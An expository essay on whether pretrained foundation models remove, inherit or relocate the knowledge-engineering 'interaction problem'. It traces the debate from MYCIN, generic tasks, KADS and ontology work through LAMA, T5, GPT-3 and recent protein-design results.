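# Do pretrained foundation models remove or inherit the interaction problem of knowledge engineering?

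## What the interaction problem is and what foundation models change

Knowledge engineering is the work of eliciting knowledge from experts and encoding it so that a program can use it. The interaction problem is that the form of the encoded knowledge depends on the intended task and on how the program reasons. In the 1980s, knowledge engineers found that they could seldom reuse the knowledge in a program with a different task because of this dependence.

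Foundation models are models that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. The most relevant here are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Whether they avoid the interaction problem is an open question. They may seem to, because nobody writes their knowledge down with a particular task in view.

### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that imitates the judgment of a specialist in a narrow field. Its knowledge base holds what the specialist knows, usually as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". Its inference engine is a general program that applies the rules to a case. Forward-chaining engines start from the known facts and add conclusions until no further rule applies. Backward-chaining engines start from a question, find the rules whose conclusions would answer it, and work back through the conditions of those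 rules, asking the user about any condition that no rule can settle.

Separating the engine from the knowledge was expected to save work, since an engineer could reuse either one without the other. In *Knowledge Engineering*, Studer, Benjamins and Fensel write that builders in the early 1980s saw their job as a transfer: the knowledge already existed in the expert's head, and the engineer only had to collect it in interviews and enter it as rules. According to the paper, this approach worked for small prototypes but failed to produce large, reliable knowledge bases that anyone could maintain.

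### The relevance reason and the encoding reason

The standard statement of the interaction problem comes from Bylander and Chandrasekaran's *Generic Tasks for Knowledge-Based Reasoning*, a 1986 workshop paper that reappeared in a journal in 1987 and in a book in 1988. In the 1988 version, they write that representing knowledge to solve a problem is "strongly affected by the nature of the problem and the inference strategy". They did not present the idea as new. Marvin Minsky and David Marr had both written that how a system represents information affects what it can easily do with it. Bylander and Chandrasekaran described the influence in the other direction, in which people who know how they will use some knowledge write it down to suit that use.

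In *Using Explicit Ontologies in KBS Development*, van Heijst, Schreiber and Wielinga summarize two reasons Bylander and Chandrasekaran gave for the interaction problem. The relevance reason is that the task largely determines which knowledge gets encoded, because modelling everything an expert knows is neither feasible nor desirable. Bylander and Chandrasekaran wrote that nobody studies a domain exhaustively, since it would take too long "and we humans are too lazy anyway". The encoding reason is that the knowledge has to be in a form the program can reason with efficiently, given its inference strategy.

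Their simplest example is a machine that can break down. To diagnose a fault, an engineer writes rules that lead from a symptom to a malfunction. To predict a malfunction's effects, the engineer writes rules that lead from the malfunction to its symptoms. The two sets of rules contain the same knowledge in some sense, but neither set works for the other task.

Bylander and Chandrasekaran argue that an engineer who writes both diagnosis and prediction rules has already taken the interaction problem into account, and has prepared the knowledge base for two tasks instead of one. Combining both sets of rules in one program can also produce unsupported conclusions. Suppose that malfunctions X, Y and Z can each cause symptom A, and that the program assigns some confidence to X. A prediction rule then yields some confidence in A. From A, the diagnosis rules yield some confidence in Y and Z, although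 nobody has observed anything that points to either.

The choice of engine also affects which rules an author writes to capture an expert's knowledge. EMYCIN, a general-purpose engine for building expert systems, let several rules bear on one conclusion, each raising or lowering the program's confidence in it. An author could therefore write many loose rules that each added a little evidence. OPS5, a rule language of the same period, applied one rule at a time, so an author had to match situations to actions much more exactly.

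Versions of the claim differ in strength. Bylander and Chandrasekaran wrote of a strong interaction and expected that "it will never go away". Studer and colleagues describe a more extreme hypothesis, that use completely determines the structure of knowledge, as the basis of Chandrasekaran's generic tasks. These are units of problem solving that each tie a type of knowledge to a way of reasoning with it. A single piece of knowledge that served two tasks unchanged would refute the extreme version, so Bylander and Chandrasekaran's more moderate version is more interesting to test. Even the moderate version has critics. Guarino, for example, in *Understanding, Building, And Using Ontologies*, accepts the encoding reason only for the way people write knowledge down and not for the knowledge itself.

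### A rule about alcoholism

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. It reasoned backward from the question of what to treat. William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and later tried to teach medical students from its rules. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) explains why this was so hard.

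Rule 535 has five conditions, in this order:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, MYCIN concludes that the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (now better known as the pneumococcus), with a certainty of 0.3, or *E. coli*, with a certainty of 0.2.

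The order of a rule's conditions makes no difference in logic, but it did in MYCIN, because the engine tested them in order and stopped as soon as one failed. With a ten-year-old patient, it stopped at the fourth condition, which tested age, so the doctor never saw a question about drinking. Swapping the last two conditions would leave this rule's conclusion the same for every patient, but the doctor may then see a question about whether a child is an alcoholic. Clancey calls the age condition a screening clause. It relies on the fact that children are seldom alcoholics, which the rule does not state.

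The earlier conditions had a larger effect, which was also left implicit. They made MYCIN determine whether the patient had an infection, then whether it was meningitis, then whether the meningitis was bacterial, before it considered particular organisms. This is a sensible diagnostic plan, from the general to the specific, but it was recorded only in the order of the conditions. The order of the rules also affected the questions, but it followed no plan. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in the order in which people had entered them, so it might ask a doctor about alcohol before steroids only because one rule had a lower number.

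MYCIN performed well as a consultant despite this. The problems appeared in GUIDON, the tutoring program that Clancey built on the same rules. A student has to learn why a doctor considers one thing before another, but GUIDON had only the order. It also lacked the reasons behind individual rules, such as the one forbidding tetracycline for children under eight. The antibiotic binds in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN could choose drugs without that information, and the rule omitted it. A student needs this explanation to remember the rule and to know when to break it, for example when the infection could kill the child and the drug would not.

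Clancey wrote before the interaction problem was stated in its standard form, but both reasons for it apply to MYCIN. The tetracycline rule left out its explanation, which prescribing did not require, and this illustrates the relevance reason. The position of the age condition illustrates the encoding reason, because it suited an engine that worked from the top down. Bylander and Chandrasekaran cite MYCIN as a sign that the separation of knowledge base and inference engine is artificial. They argue that, in practice, this separation forced builders to hide their strategy inside the rules.

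Clancey and colleagues recovered the knowledge by rebuilding the rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the diagnostic strategy separate from the medical facts. This took many hours of consultation with the original authors. A decade later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) was less sure what such rewriting achieves. One can replace the screening clause with a separate rule that a patient under 13 is probably not an alcoholic. He asked in what sense this made the meaning more explicit, since MYCIN had no understanding of alcoholism in either case.

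### How a language model acquires knowledge

A language model comes by a fact about alcoholism in a different way. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, often many billions of them. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the usual measure of error is

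L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed. A training procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces L, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A network that gives a high probability to "pneumococcus" after a sentence about meningitis in alcoholics has a lower error than one that does not. Facts get into the weights because they help with prediction.

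No one writes these facts in by hand, and no line in the finished model corresponds to Rule 535. A single fact may depend on many weights, which are also used for other facts and for processing grammar and style. A language model therefore has no obvious equivalent of the split between knowledge base and inference engine. An engineer could find out why MYCIN asked a question by reading its rules, but researchers studying a language model have to test its answers or measure its internal activity while it runs.

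A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions or reason. Developers train it on examples of requests with good responses, and they adjust the weights to favour responses that people or other models rate highly. They also reward correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. This encourages thinking, which is text the model generates before its final answer. Post-training can also add knowledge, since it changes the same weights, but its main purpose is to change how the model responds.

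A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model. In ordinary use the model's weights stay fixed, so anything specific to the task has to come from the inference context, which consists of the instructions, their wording and format, any worked examples, and any documents that a person or search program has added. *Knowledge Engineering using Large Language Models* (2023) explores a future in which knowledge engineering consists entirely of writing such text. Engineers would program modules of knowledge in natural language alone, and experts would no longer need someone to translate their knowledge into a formal language.

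Pretraining thus weakens the relevance reason considerably. Developers do choose and filter their text, but they do not leave out tetracycline's effect on teeth just because a prescribing program can manage without it. The effect of pretraining on the encoding reason is less clear. No engineer chooses how the knowledge is encoded, but training still produces an encoding, one that is good for predicting the next token in texts like those in the training data. Predicting everything that people write may be so general a task that the encoding favours no particular use, or it may be a task like any other, with an encoding suited to it. Much of the disagreement about language models is over which of these is nearer the truth.

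### Three predictions

Few language model researchers use the term "interaction problem", so the three positions below are reconstructed from work on related questions, such as how models store facts and how they react to prompts. Each leads to a prediction that experiments can check. Suppose, for example, that a model's training text included a textbook sentence saying that alcoholism raises the risk of pneumococcal meningitis.

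If foundation models remove the interaction problem, a model should be able to apply knowledge it has already acquired to new tasks and formats without anyone preparing that knowledge again. Given a plain request, it should be able to use the textbook fact to suggest a diagnosis, explain the risk to a student or fill in a table. If accuracy regularly fell when the form of a request changed but its meaning stayed the same, that would count against the removal view.

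On the inheritance view, the problem persists inside the model. Whether the model can use a fact should depend on how closely the question matches the form in which the model learned it. The model might correctly complete a textbook sentence linking alcoholism to pneumococcal meningitis, yet omit alcoholism when a user asks who is at risk of the disease. Experiments in which models learn facts in one form and reliably produce them in others would be evidence against this view.

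The relocation view holds that the work of preparing a system for a task has moved from the knowledge base to the inference context. A model can serve many tasks, but someone still has to choose the guidelines, instructions, examples and format for each one. The view would be weakened if plain requests worked as well as carefully prepared ones.

Inheritance and relocation both predict format sensitivity, a change in a model's answers when the form of the prompt changes but its meaning does not. Format sensitivity is evidence against removal, but it cannot distinguish inheritance from relocation. To do that, an experimenter must first establish that the model has encoded the fact, meaning that it can reproduce the fact in at least one context close to its training text. The experimenter can then test recall, which means producing an encoded fact when the question is worded differently or asked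 from the other direction. If recall fails however carefully the request is worded, the result supports inheritance. If instructions or examples written for the task restore recall, the result supports relocation. If the model never encoded the fact, the failure is ignorance and has no bearing on any of the three hypotheses.

Every request has some wording, so removal cannot mean that a model works without a prompt. A prompt that someone has drafted, tried on sample cases and revised for one task can reasonably count as preparation, while a request that a competent colleague would understand does not. A standing instruction that a company writes once and attaches to everything falls in between, and is weak evidence for relocation because the work does not recur with each new task.

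## How knowledge engineers disputed reusable knowledge before language models

From the late 1980s through the 1990s, knowledge engineers argued over whether people could encode knowledge once and use it for many tasks. The clearest exchange came in 1988, when *The Knowledge Engineering Review* published a paper by B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, three commentaries on it, and his reply. The removal, inheritance and relocation views of language models each continue an argument from these years.

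### Generic tasks

In *Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems*, Chandrasekaran compared the rule and logic languages of the time to low-level assembly language. An engine that fires every rule whose conditions match works the same way whether it is designing a car or diagnosing a faulty one, although the two jobs call for different reasoning. He proposed building systems from generic tasks instead. Each generic task has a fixed kind of input and output, a form for the knowledge it needs, and a procedure, which he called its control, for using that knowledge.

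One generic task is hierarchical classification. It takes a description of a situation as a set of features and returns the most specific category that fits, or several categories if different parts of the situation need them. Its knowledge is a hierarchy of categories and, for each category, patterns that show how well the features match it. Its control procedure is to establish and refine. The program starts at the top of the hierarchy and computes its confidence in a category. If the confidence is high, the program establishes the category and refines it by testing the subcategories. If the confidence is low, the program rejects the category and skips everything below it.

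Chandrasekaran's worked example diagnoses a car's fuel system in CSRL, a language for hierarchical classification. The category "fuel system problem" includes "bad fuel" and "fuel mixture problem", and "bad fuel" includes low octane, water and dirt. Confidence runs from −3 (ruled out) to 3 (confirmed). To test for bad fuel, the program first checks whether the car is slow to respond or hard to start. If either is true, bad fuel scores −3 and the program drops it along with its three subcategories. Otherwise, bad fuel scores 3 if the car knocks or pings during acceleration, and 1 if it doesn't. The program then checks when the trouble began relative to the last fuel purchase. If the timing does not count against bad fuel, a 3 stays at 3 and a 1 rises to 2. Either score is enough to establish bad fuel, and the program goes on to test for low octane, water and dirt.

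These patterns are efficient for diagnosis but of little use for other tasks. They link engine knocking to bad fuel without giving the reason, so an engineer designing a fuel system would learn almost nothing from them. Chandrasekaran described such knowledge as compiled for its task.

He left diagnosis off his list of generic tasks because it mixes several kinds of knowledge and reasoning. In his design for a diagnostic system, a classifier passes its plausible faults to another generic task, abductive assembly, which looks for the simplest set of faults that explains all the observations. Suppose a car's engine runs roughly and its brake pedal is hard to push. The classifier may propose both a punctured vacuum hose and a failure of the brake assistance. In some cars the engine's vacuum also assists the brakes, so the punctured hose can explain both symptoms and the assembler can keep it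 as the only fault.

Under this scheme, an engineer could reuse only the reasoning. CSRL worked for both engines and diseases, but someone still had to write each hierarchy in CSRL's terms. Chandrasekaran accepted the interaction problem and tried to make use of it. If the form of knowledge depends on the reasoning, an engineer who knows the reasoning in advance also knows what to ask the expert.

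### One large knowledge base

In *Responses to "Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems"*, Johnson and Zualkernan liked the analysis but objected that nobody yet had a way to map a domain's knowledge onto a generic task. Iwasaki, Keller and Feigenbaum raised a deeper objection in the same set of responses. They agreed that engineers needed task-specific tools but disliked the knowledge bases that would result. An engineer who had built a large knowledge base for designing a device would have to build another from scratch to diagnose the device's faults, and the second would contain largely the same knowledge in another form.

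Their example was a car manufacturer, which has to design, plan, test and diagnose many slightly different models. They suggested that it build one knowledge base covering what all cars have in common, including their physical structure, the relevant physics, government regulations and common sense about cars. Programs could reason from this base directly or, when speed mattered, generate smaller bases from it, each in the form one task needed. The three were starting work on such a base for physics and engineering, where a subject like thermodynamics applies equally to refrigerators, air conditioners and power plants.

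Someone who thinks pretrained models remove the interaction problem can make almost the same argument, with pretraining as the way to build the shared store of knowledge.

Iwasaki and her colleagues also conceded that people may not, in general, be able to represent knowledge without assuming something about its use. Their remedy was a representation language in which people could state those assumptions as explicitly as possible. Pretraining offers no equivalent, because nobody records the assumptions under which a model's weights come to encode a fact.

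In *An answer to commentators on the paper "Generic tasks as building blocks"*, Chandrasekaran granted that his examples used knowledge compiled for single tasks, but denied that his approach required this. His laboratory had developed a functional representation, which describes how a device's structure produces its behaviour and therefore its function. A program could derive the hierarchy of malfunctions that CSRL needed from this description. If the device's design changed, an engineer would update the description, and the diagnostic knowledge would change automatically.

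This is close to the commentators' own plan to generate task-specific bases from a general one, and Chandrasekaran wrote that both sides were pursuing the same enterprise. They differed over the source from which the programs would derive everything else. The commentators hoped to write that source in a general language. Chandrasekaran regarded his functional representation as one more generic task, with its own inputs, outputs and inferences, and thought a general language could only be a union of languages, each suited to one such task. He wrote that earlier general languages had usually become general "by suppressing distinctions that are task-specific", which meant leaving out the links between knowledge and its use. Whoever uses the knowledge then has to supply those links again.

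He also denied that scientific depth makes a representation general. Equations can express the laws of physics, engineering formulas derived from those laws, and purely empirical findings. CSRL, a supposedly shallow language, could represent the periodic table, while a supposedly deep description of structure and behaviour could represent a shaman's beliefs about how a voodoo doll works.

According to the inheritance view, which takes Chandrasekaran's side of the exchange, a model's knowledge stays tied to particular wordings and purposes, and broad training text only increases their number.

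### KADS and the task-neutral layer

KADS, a European methodology for building knowledge-based systems, was the most systematic attempt to keep domain knowledge free of its use. Bredeweg (1992), in *Expertise in Qualitative Prediction of Behaviour*, describes its four layers:

- The domain layer holds facts, such as that a push-button is a kind of switch.
- The inference layer holds basic reasoning steps, which refer to facts only by the role they play. A faulty transistor, for example, may be a hypothesis at one stage of a diagnosis and the conclusion at another.
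- The task layer arranges these steps to reach a goal.
- The strategic layer controls the reasoning as a whole.

KADS required the domain layer to be neutral between tasks. For example, two inference steps could use the fact that a push-button is a kind of switch. "Specify" moves from switch to push-button and adds detail, while "abstract" moves from push-button to switch and removes it. The fact is not tied to either direction, unlike the separate rules for diagnosis and prediction that Bylander and Chandrasekaran had described.

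Another of Bredeweg's examples shows that the representation depends on the task, even in the layer that is supposed to be task-neutral. If a program needs only the weight and colour of an audio amplifier, an engineer can represent the amplifier as a single concept with two attributes. If the program has to find a fault, the engineer should represent the amplifier as a structure with many parts.

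Bredeweg reports Chandrasekaran's opposition to the neutral layer but leaves the matter open, since the thesis dealt with only one task, predicting how a device will behave. Bredeweg does mention that large parts of the thesis's framework for prediction could be reused directly for diagnosis. This counts against a strong form of the interaction problem, because Bylander and Chandrasekaran had used diagnosis and prediction to illustrate it. The diagnosis in question reasons from a model of how the device works, and such models require more computation. Bredeweg notes that the closer a representation comes to the full theory of a domain, the more kinds of problem it can serve, and the less efficient the reasoning is likely to become. An engineer can thus avoid the encoding reason to some extent by accepting more computation.

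By the mid-1990s, some of the people who developed the KADS methodology had lost confidence in the neutral layer. Two of them, Schreiber and Wielinga, joined van Heijst in advising engineers to build an ontology specific to the application early in each project. An ontology is an explicit description of the kinds of things and relations in a domain. They still wanted reuse, so they proposed a library of parts from which engineers could assemble the application's ontology. Each concept in the library would have a label showing how much it depended on a domain and on a method of reasoning.

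### Guarino's defence of independent knowledge

Guarino answered in 1996 that this gave too much weight to the interaction problem. His argument relies on Allen Newell's 1982 distinction between the knowledge level, which concerns what a system knows, and the symbol level, which concerns how that knowledge is written down. Guarino places Bylander and Chandrasekaran's claim at the symbol level because it is about representing knowledge. He then restates it at the knowledge level as the narrower claim that the problem affects which knowledge is required. This version keeps the relevance reason but not the encoding reason. Even the relevance reason is weaker than it looks, because knowledge can be relevant to a task without being specific to it.

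Guarino's example is a car that people drive, maintain, troubleshoot and repair. Traffic regulations matter only for driving, and good maintenance practices only for maintenance. All four tasks can use the same basic knowledge of the car's structure if it is detailed enough. A driver may need to know only that the pedal works the brakes, while a mechanic needs to know the parts in between, so a description written for the mechanic can serve both. According to Guarino, the granularity of this knowledge depends on the task. Engineers who want to reuse knowledge must therefore record more detail than their present task needs, in the hope that later uses will justify the extra work.

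Guarino also worried that belief in the interaction problem could become self-fulfilling, because someone who expects a concept to be specific to one program will not try to generalise it. Van Heijst and colleagues had labelled the concept of cost in CASNET, an early medical expert system, as specific to CASNET's way of ranking hypotheses. Guarino thought this was unnecessary. CASNET ranked hypotheses by their weight relative to their cost, as other systems might, so an engineer could define its cost as a special case of the cost in any such ranking.

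His argument is a good one against the idea that every task needs its own facts. It is less helpful for building a program, because a program can only use knowledge in some written form. The argument fits the view that pretrained models remove the interaction problem, since broad training text supplies far more detail than any single task would justify collecting. But it does not establish whether a model can use that detail when a request takes an unfamiliar form.

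Chandrasekaran later came to agree partly with Guarino. In *The Ontology of Tasks and Methods* (1998), Chandrasekaran, Josephson and Benjamins wrote that what exists should not depend on what anyone wants to do with the knowledge, although what people choose to write down does. An ontology of fruit for selecting pesticides would cover different aspects of fruit from one for chefs. On this view, relevance still depends on the task, but several tasks might share an ontology.

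### Ontologies and problem-solving methods

During the 1990s, researchers increasingly paired ontologies with problem-solving methods, which describe the steps of a kind of reasoning independently of any domain. In *Knowledge-System Technology*, Benjamins and Gómez Pérez present this combination as a possible solution to the interaction problem. Each method comes with stated assumptions about the knowledge it needs and the problems it can solve. The dependence between knowledge and use remains, but an engineer can see it and allow for it, much as Iwasaki, Keller and Feigenbaum had asked.

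One such method is propose-and-revise, which extends a partial design step by step and repairs it when it breaks a constraint. Fensel, in *An Ontology-based Broker*, considers how to use it to assign employees to offices. The domain knowledge includes the rules that smokers should not share a room with non-smokers and that two people on the same project should not share a room. These rules determine whether an assignment is acceptable, but the method also requires knowledge of how to extend an incomplete assignment and how to fix a bad one, which an expert has to provide. An engineer who had recorded only the rules about sharing would have to go back and ask the expert for this knowledge.

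Fensel proposed to connect domains, tasks and methods through adapters, which translate between their vocabularies. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe how much work such connections require. Suppose someone wants a program to work out what is wrong with a patient, and a library lists a suitable method under "classify a situation". Even with standard terminology, the builder must recognise that the problem is one of diagnosis and that classification can sometimes solve it, then match diseases to the method's categories and symptoms to its observations. More general methods require more of this work, a difficulty known as the usability-reusability trade-off.

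According to the relocation view, the ontology and the method are both reusable, and people spend their effort fitting them to each new task.

### The record of reuse

Visser and Bench-Capon's *On the Reusability of Ontologies in Knowledge-System Design* gives one of the more detailed accounts of successful reuse. Their ontology divides legal knowledge into norms, acts and descriptions of concepts. It was the basis for encoding a substantial part of the Dutch Unemployment Benefits Act and for two systems that used the encoded knowledge. One system decided whether a case fell into a given legal category, and the other looked for a sequence of actions that would lead to a desired legal outcome. The two systems shared most of their encoded domain knowledge as well as the ontology.

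The two systems used that knowledge differently. The assessment system used descriptions of legal acts, such as murder, to classify what had happened. The planner had to propose physical acts, because a person cannot carry out a legal classification. The developers had also tried to commit the encoding to as few tasks and methods as possible, but Visser and Bench-Capon found it was still tailored to the chosen methods. The planner built its plans from elementary actions, and one that worked at several levels of detail would have needed abstract actions as well. The ontology would not have had to change, since it could already represent such actions as events or processes. But an ontology is easier to reuse partly because it contains less. It provides the terms for stating a law, and someone still has to encode the law.

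Attempts to reuse methods had mixed results. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that system builders used CSRL widely, which is real reuse of reasoning, although the builders had to recognise for themselves that they had a classification problem. Fensel could find only a few examples of anyone reusing an implemented problem-solving method. He explains this partly by the implementations' dependence on particular software and hardware, and partly by how hard people found it to tell whether a method suited their problem and the knowledge they had. Outlines of methods did better than finished programs. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) describe skeletal models of problem solving as the main device for structuring knowledge acquisition, with the engineer filling in whatever depended on the domain.

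Reusing the contents of a knowledge base took considerable work beyond translating its notation. *Using Prior Knowledge* (2000), a case study of building a new base from existing ones, divides the process into translating the notation, comprehending what others had written, slicing out the part needed, reformulating it and merging it with the rest. Benjamins and Gómez Pérez recall that researchers in a US effort in 1991 hoped developers would soon assemble new systems from reusable components and write only the specialised parts. They report considerable progress on the concepts but judge the field still far from that goal.

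Controlled evidence is scarce. In *Structuring Knowledge Acquisition Through Generic Tasks*, Srikanth (1989) tested whether generic tasks help engineers to elicit knowledge, using interview transcripts from a project to build an expert system for pricing stock options. The developers had interviewed a market maker in 12 sessions of one to two hours over four months, without following any particular framework. Srikanth afterwards analysed the market maker's work into generic tasks, derived from them what the interviewers should have looked for, and compared this with the transcripts.

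The interviews had focused on how the expert generated price quotes and contained almost nothing about how he revised his opinion of the market or reviewed his own holdings. Even on quotes, he had described several ways of setting the spread between buying and selling prices, but the interviewers had not found out when he used each one. The generic task framework would have prompted them to ask. Srikanth concluded that the framework could improve the coverage, clarity and depth of what engineers collect, but was incomplete because it had no task for choosing among alternatives.

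This is weak evidence. Nobody conducted interviews guided by generic tasks, so the study compares real transcripts with a list of things to ask about, which Srikanth derived from the same transcripts. The study used one expert and had no objective measure of quality. It also concerns collecting knowledge for a single system, so it isn't evidence about whether another system could have used that knowledge. Later work on problem-solving methods added little evidence. *Evaluation Issues for Problem Solving Methods* concludes that the methods "have found questions, but not answers". It reports that researchers had seldom run an experiment several times with some variation between trials, and names five exceptions.

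Proponents of situated cognition raised a more radical objection to reuse. They hold that the knowledge people need depends heavily on the situation, and they doubted that anyone could write down a piece of knowledge once and for all. The useful form may be "A causes B" in one situation, "A causes B after one second" in another, and "A causes B unless D or E is true" in a third, and the list of qualifications might never end. Chandrasekaran and colleagues replied that such changes mostly affect the statements in a knowledge base, and that the ontology behind them probably changes much less. They wanted researchers to test this by starting from one situation, varying it and the task in small steps, and tracking which parts of the knowledge had to change. A researcher can vary the request to a language model thousands of times without changing its weights, whereas each step with an expert system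 could mean more work for an engineer.

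## The case that broad pretraining removes the problem

Bylander and Chandrasekaran's two reasons for the interaction problem, relevance and encoding, both assume an engineer with limited time who has to decide what to write down and which program to write it for. Pretraining does not need that engineer, so someone can accept everything they wrote about expert systems and still think that pretraining removes the problem. The argument below combines claims that researchers made separately, mostly between 2019 and 2021, and restates them in terms of these two reasons.

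### The argument

1. The interaction problem has two grounds, the relevance reason and the encoding reason. If neither applies, the problem does not arise.
2. Predicting very varied text favours whatever knowledge helps with many kinds of text at once, so no single task determines what a model stores.
3. Training adjusts the stored knowledge and the procedure that uses it together, and the same procedure handles every request. Nobody has to fit the knowledge to a reasoner.
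4. A plain request is enough to direct that procedure to a new task.
5. Therefore, people can use a pretrained model's knowledge for new tasks without preparing it again.

The second premise addresses the relevance reason. The fact that alcoholism raises the risk of pneumococcal meningitis helps predict the next word in a case report, a textbook chapter, an exam question and a vaccination leaflet. The case report moves from a patient who drinks to a likely organism, while the leaflet moves from the disease to the people at risk. A network has a limited number of weights, so the most efficient way to predict all four may be to store the fact once, in a form it can use for every kind of text.

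This also suggests an answer to Chandrasekaran, who complained that general languages leave out the links between knowledge and its use. Training text includes many of those links. Doctors write about how they reached a diagnosis, and teachers write explanations for students, so a model can learn both a fact and what people do with it from the same text.

The encoding reason still partly holds under the third premise, because a language model's knowledge must fit its way of reasoning, just as MYCIN's rules had to suit its inference engine. But a poor fit leads to prediction error, which training reduces. Since the reasoning procedure is the same for every later task, the knowledge may need to be fitted to it only once.

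### How the idea developed

The oldest part of the argument is a preference for learning over handwritten knowledge. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built in what they knew, and later lost to general methods that used far more computation. Sutton concluded that developers should build in only the methods that let a system make its own discoveries. Bredeweg had noted that a representation tends to need more computation the more kinds of problem it can serve, which would matter less if computation kept getting cheaper, as Sutton expected. But Sutton made no claim about using one body of knowledge for many tasks, and his chess example, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess.

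Later that year, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) made the most direct comparison with knowledge engineering. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, they asked whether a language model could stand in for a conventional knowledge base. A conventional base needs a schema (a fixed list of the kinds of things and relations it can hold) and software that extracts facts from text and fits them to the schema. Language models, they wrote, "require no schema engineering" and allow questions about an open class of relations.

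"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" tested whether pretrained models can recall facts by turning facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checking which word the model ranked first. The best model was BERT-large, which Google had trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia and books. On about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. A knowledge base that standard software had extracted from sentences stating those facts scored 33.8%, with generous help in matching names. BERT-large reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations.

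The test covered many facts, but the models used them only to fill in a blank. Petroni and colleagues wrote a template for each relation by hand and found that other templates gave better or worse results for some relations. They therefore treated their scores as a lower bound on the knowledge in the models. They warned that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together without understanding the sentences. They hoped that such work could lead to representations that "transfer factual and commonsense knowledge reliably to downstream tasks".

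Specialists in knowledge bases were divided. Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, argued that language models were unsuitable replacements for explicit knowledge bases but could help people extend and correct them. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) is more favourable. It repeats the point that nobody has to engineer a schema, and describes how researchers approached merging product records by asking a language model whether two products are the same.

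Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced T5 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. T5 takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, and a short prefix, such as "translate English to German:", specifies the task. This let them apply "the same model, objective, training procedure, and decoding process" to translation, summarisation, question answering and classification. They described pretraining as a way to develop general-purpose knowledge that nobody supplies explicitly.

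However, T5 still needed fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, T5 is stronger evidence that many tasks can share a starting point than that they can share the same knowledge unchanged.

T5's training text also complicates the second premise. Raffel and colleagues filtered a large crawl of the web down to about 750 gigabytes. They kept only English pages because most of their test tasks were in English. They also removed every page that contained a curly bracket, to exclude source code, which they considered unlikely to help with any of those tasks. Both decisions apply the relevance reason to a whole collection of text instead of to single facts. Developers can reduce the effect by keeping more kinds of text, as they have since done with code, but they still decide what a model will have the chance to learn.

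OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, made fine-tuning unnecessary for many tasks. With few-shot prompting, a user could put a task description and a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model would attempt the task with its weights unchanged. For example, after seeing a few sums of small numbers, GPT-3 could usually add two new ones correctly. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, wrote that GPT-3 did "a passable job on a wide range of tasks" without explicit training on many of them. They added that nobody had specifically trained it to learn from prompts or anticipated that it would.

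Their Stanford University report introduced the term "foundation model". It describes developers adapting almost all of the best language systems from a few pretrained models, a degree of reuse that knowledge engineers in the 1990s had only hoped for. But the Stanford researchers chose the word "foundation" because such a model is "itself incomplete but serves as the common basis" for task-specific models. They rejected "general-purpose model" partly because it does not convey the need for adaptation. Their claim is therefore weaker than the conclusion of the removal argument, and someone who holds the relocation view could accept it.

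### General models and proteins

Models have become far more capable since 2021, and protein research offers a good recent test of their breadth. Specialised models already do many jobs in this field, and general models have begun to attempt them. A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order, called the sequence, helps determine the three-dimensional shape the chain folds into, which influences what the protein does.

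Some of the best support for the second premise comes from the specialised models. Protein language models learn to predict amino acids in sequences, much as a text model learns to predict words. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review of foundation models in biology, these models are not given the chemical properties of amino acids, yet they learn to group amino acids by electric charge and by how strongly they repel water. The probabilities the models assign also predict the effects of mutations, although their training includes no measurements of those effects. Researchers have also used general protein language models to improve antibodies without training them for that purpose. A single prediction task produced knowledge that serves several others, but researchers had to work out how to extract it for each purpose, for example by comparing the probabilities of a normal and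 a mutated sequence.

A general language model accepts requests in words. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary programming tools. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* contrasts these models with specialised ones, each of which accepts particular kinds of input and cannot easily take in new kinds of information without new software or more training. This limitation is much like the interaction problem, with a trained network in place of a rule base. Researchers using GPT-6.2 could ask where a small molecule would attach to a protein and, if they already knew which two atoms formed a bond, add that to the prompt.

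The main laboratory experiment tested minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, with the attachment site marked on each, and wrote code that generated minibinder shapes. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, then proposed amino acid sequences that might fold into those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, of which 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another. It adds that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported higher rates, though these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and how they define binding.

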